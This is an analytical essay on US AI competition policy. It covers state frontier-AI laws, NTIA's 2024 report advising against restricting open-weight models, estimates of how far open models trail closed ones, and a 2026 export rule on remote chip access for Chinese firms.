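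Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI* recounts an October 2025 WIRED report that the FTC had removed at least three AI posts from Khan's time, including the one on open weights. Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* connected the removals to the administration's wish to weaken AI regulation. That wish does not explain why the FTC removed the open-weights post, since the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models.

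In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify their own rules that reduce competition, including any that create unnecessary barriers to entry, and the FTC asked the public for examples. Khan's FTC had done nothing similar for AI. But the review covered federal rules, and no federal law required developers of foundation models to obtain a licence or pass safety tests.

In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He argued that fifty different sets of rules would be difficult to comply with, especially for start-ups. The order also required the FTC to issue a policy statement on how the ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2025).

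The cost of a patchwork of state laws depends on how much they differ. If a safety report costs $2 million to prepare and $200,000 to adapt for each further state, a developer pays $2.4 million for three states, rather than the $6 million that three separate reports would cost. If each state required its own tests, the cost would rise much faster, and a start-up might give up on some states.

### State laws that exempt smaller developers

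The order could not repeal state laws, and three large states now have similar ones. California's SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047, has been in force since January 2026. It requires companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

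New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large frontier developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue, to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit, which no other state requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

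Because of these limits, most small firms have little reason to fear direct costs. A company that sells a legal research tool built on someone else's model has no duties under SB 53. Even a well-funded newcomer that trains a very large model is exempt from the heavier duties in California and New York until its revenue passes $500 million. Altman's licensing proposal had no such exemption and would have applied to that newcomer before it sold anything.

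A growing company's costs still jump when it crosses the threshold, but even a $2 million audit would be small compared with the cost of training a leading model. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is smaller still, at $1 million, and would matter little to a company that earns $50 billion.

A revenue threshold cannot protect start-ups from a rule that makes their suppliers stop publishing weights. SB 53 is unlikely to have this effect, because a company can publish both its weights and a safety framework, but a federal restriction on open weights could. On 24 July 2026 a coalition led by Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta wrote a letter asking Washington to avoid premature limits on downloadable models, and the letter had 50 signatories within a day, according to Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models*. In the letter, which Microsoft published, the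 signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, but argue that a ban is the wrong response. Their case for openness resembles Khan's, though Nvidia also has a commercial interest, because it sells the chips that many open models run on.

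## The 2024 NTIA report on open-weight models

Two years before Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta wrote their letter, NTIA considered whether to restrict downloadable models and advised against it for the time being.

### The consultation and the test of marginal risk

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023 that required the Commerce Department to consult the public about "dual-use" foundation models with widely available weights, and then to advise the president on their risks and benefits and how to respond to them. Under the order's definition, dual-use models have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that could seriously threaten security or public health, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

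NTIA's notice in the Federal Register (2024) opened the consultation, which ran from 26 February to 27 March 2024. NTIA asked how open weights affect competition, how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, and whether anyone could regain control of weights after their release. It also asked how to balance innovation, competition and security, but it did not directly ask how a restriction would burden new firms. The 332 replies were a main source for NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

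NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, the risk that publishing a model's weights adds to the risk from closed models and existing technology. To count, a risk had to be greater for open models than for comparable closed ones, and greater than the risk from smaller AI models and other technology, such as search engines. It also had to come from future open models and add to the risk from those already in circulation, because a restriction can do little about weights that people have already downloaded.

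For example, suppose a new open model would enable 100 people to write a certain kind of malicious software. If 60 of them could get the same help from a closed model or a search engine, and another 30 from an older open model, the marginal risk comes from the remaining 10. Under this test, a developer that publishes weights isn't held responsible for dangers that its closed competitors also create. NTIA added that publishing an unsafe model can still be unwise when equally unsafe systems already exist.

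The test works less well when models improve in small steps. If each of ten successive models enables 10 more people to write the software, no single release looks very dangerous, but together they have enabled 100. A government that relied on marginal risk would also need to compare new models with models from several years earlier.

### Expensive to train and cheap to copy

*Competition, Innovation, and Research*, the NTIA report's chapter on markets, explains that a foundation model, like a television programme and unlike a car, costs a great deal to make once and little to copy. Training GPT-4 cost about $100 million, which would be $1 per customer for a company with 100 million customers but $100 per customer for a company with one million. The larger company can charge less or spend more on its next model, and NTIA thought the market might end up with one dominant firm or a handful.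 The comparison with television is imperfect because a model uses computing power every time it answers a question, and this cost grows with the number of customers.

NTIA illustrated the gap in resources by comparing public research funding with Meta's spending on chips. A January 2023 request sought $2.6 billion over six years for the National AI Research Resource, a public programme to give researchers computing power and data. NTIA estimated that Meta would spend over $7 billion on chips in 2024 alone, about sixteen times the programme's yearly average. It multiplied 350,000 Nvidia chips by a modest price of $20,000 each. But Meta aimed to have 350,000 chips in total by the end of the year, so the estimate may include chips it had bought earlier. The comparison is also between public researchers and one of the world's richest companies, so it does not show what a start-up with investors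 could afford.

NTIA thought open weights were unlikely to change much upstream, because a firm still needs the chips to train a leading model. It expected a larger effect downstream, for much the same reasons that Khan gave that month. It added that a start-up using open weights is safer from a large developer that might cut off a promising competitor. But NTIA saw limits to these benefits. Developers of open models usually cannot see how people use them, so they learn less from users than closed developers do. And if customers choose free models, companies may have less reason to pay for expensive research.

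Open weights can also create a false impression of competition. Suppose 50 start-ups sell products built on one company's open model and run on three companies' clouds. Customers have 50 products to choose from, but one company decides whether the next model will be open, and three set the price of computing power. NTIA noted that a large company might publish weights partly to make its technology the standard and push competitors out. A count of models, such as the CMA's figure of more than 330, is therefore weak evidence of how many firms control the models and computing power that others need.

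NTIA may have underestimated how much open models would affect the leading companies. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that a model from Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index in October 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. A downloadable model that good limits what closed developers can charge. But Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters, and Moonshot built it on its own earlier model, which required a great many chips to train. NTIA was probably right that a newcomer could not reach the frontier with access to other firms' weights alone.

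### Did NTIA call regulation a barrier to entry?

In its chapter on competition, NTIA said that open weights make entry cheaper, which implies that restricting them should make entry more expensive. Its policy chapters warned that restrictions would make models harder to inspect, slow research and perhaps drive investment and talent abroad, but did not list higher barriers for start-ups among the drawbacks. NTIA expected limits on access to place "substantial burdens" on open models, so it wanted the government to have strong evidence of danger before introducing any.

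NTIA's endnotes quote two commenters on how restrictions could affect competition and new firms. Databricks, a software company that has released an open model, said the biggest risks it saw would come from prohibiting open weights, which it said would harm competition, among other things. Engine, a group that speaks for start-ups, urged policymakers to recognise how "policy-related barriers" to open resources would affect new firms. Neither quotation includes an estimate of the harm or names a firm that a restriction would have kept out of the market, and both organisations had an interest in the outcome.

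NTIA was more direct about monitoring, which it went on to recommend. It wrote that monitoring duties could be costly for companies, "especially for smaller companies in the AI value chain". The CMA gave a similar warning about rules that only larger firms can afford, and neither agency gave a figure.

How much a restriction would raise barriers depends on what start-ups could still use. If publishing new weights were banned, downstream firms would keep the weights they had already downloaded, so they would lose little at first. After a year or two, their models would be well behind the closed models their competitors could afford. But they might still be able to download foreign weights, and NTIA acknowledged that the dangers would also persist if other countries did not impose similar restrictions. An American ban could therefore do little for safety and have little effect on many downstream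 firms, while shutting out American developers that compete by publishing their models.

### Wait, but be ready to act

NTIA weighed three policies. The government could restrict weights, for example by banning their publication, licensing the firms that receive them or making developers widen access in stages. This might keep dangerous tools from criminals and hostile states, but would harm research and investment. It could also leave developers alone or even subsidise open models, which would burden companies least but leave officials poorly prepared if a serious danger appeared. NTIA preferred the third policy, which was to keep weights unrestricted for now while the government watched the technology closely.

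The report advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and then act if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits. For each danger, officials would choose warning signs and a threshold at which to consider intervening. An appendix gave the example of a model that someone with a specialised master's degree could use to make a weapon. If that person could also buy the materials from a specialist supplier without legal restrictions, NTIA said the government should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. Controls on the materials would not add costs for most AI start-ups.

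Part of the evidence would come from audits. NTIA said the government might require them for certain closed models, especially those more capable than the best open ones. Leading developers would then bear most of the cost. But unlike the revenue thresholds in later state laws, this approach could burden a newcomer with no sales if its first closed model was among the best.

Waiting for evidence also carries a risk, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. If a published model turns out to be dangerous, a later law can punish the developer but cannot remove every copy. NTIA accepted this and conceded that evidence for restricting a model might arrive only after its developer had released it.

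NTIA proposed studying closed models first, since they usually gain new abilities before open ones. Officials could test a leading closed model and decide whether to act before open models caught up, a period NTIA called the "policymaking runway". NTIA also argued that a ban on open-weight models in 2024 would have cut off evidence the government needed. It judged that no model at the time, open or closed, gave more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than sources already on the internet.

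This answer is reasonable only if the government is monitoring the risks and has enough time to respond to them. NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

### What the government did in 2025 and 2026

The advice not to restrict open weights survived the change of president. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have placed export controls on certain model weights but exempted published ones. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed most of it, including the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked NTIA to help smaller businesses adopt open models.

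The government built at least part of the monitoring. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, but the Commerce Department kept its AI Safety Institute under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In autumn 2025 the centre published tests comparing open-weight models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with American models, which is close to what NTIA proposed. It is unclear whether any agency set the thresholds that NTIA also proposed. Without them, officials who find that an open model is dangerous have no agreed point at which to act.

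### How long is the runway?

Private researchers now publish estimates of the gap between open and closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each open model a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

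The runway was shorter than 93 days because it ended when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. The gap was then only 64 days, and a 60-day public comment period on a new restriction would have used nearly all of it. NTIA's runway had been about as short, since Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released a week before NTIA's report, was 71 days behind by the same measure.

Other tests show a longer gap, which would give the government more time. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. Private tests may be more reliable, since a developer can train a model on public questions, even by accident. As Raschka points out, closed developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models,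 so officials with access to those models could start sooner.

The danger of waiting is also easier to see than it was in 2024. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a finding that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. A closed model might do the same, so the finding does not establish the marginal risk of open weights. But the developer of a closed model can watch for such use and block it, and nobody can do that for every copy of GLM 5.3. Still, NTIA had advised officials to consider remedies other than restricting weights. One remedy here would be to deliver fixes to users faster, which would not raise any AI developer's cost of entry.

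### The chip rule of November 2026

A government can also slow the makers of open models without restricting weights. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which took effect on 19 November 2026, limits Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Morrison Foerster explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about 0.2% of the 350,000 that Meta planned to have in 2024. Data centres that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

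The rule is meant to protect national security. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using remote access to get around existing limits on shipping advanced chips. The US government does not want China to use American computing power to build AI, including military systems, that could threaten the United States.

Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months but expects to need twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources. This is a worst-case forecast, since the rule requires licences and the government could grant some. It is still a more specific estimate of how a government rule might hold back a challenger than anything in the CMA or NTIA reports.

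The rule creates a barrier under Stigler's definition, because Moonshot's American competitors can rent the same chips without this obstacle. Start-ups anywhere that build on Moonshot's models could lose too. Suppose each new Kimi model is 64 days behind when its weights come out, and no other open model is better. The best open model would then be about five months behind on average with a release every six months, and about eight months behind with one a year. The real loss would probably be smaller, since start-ups could switch to Ergo or another open model. The delay would also give officials more time to test closed models before open ones caught up.
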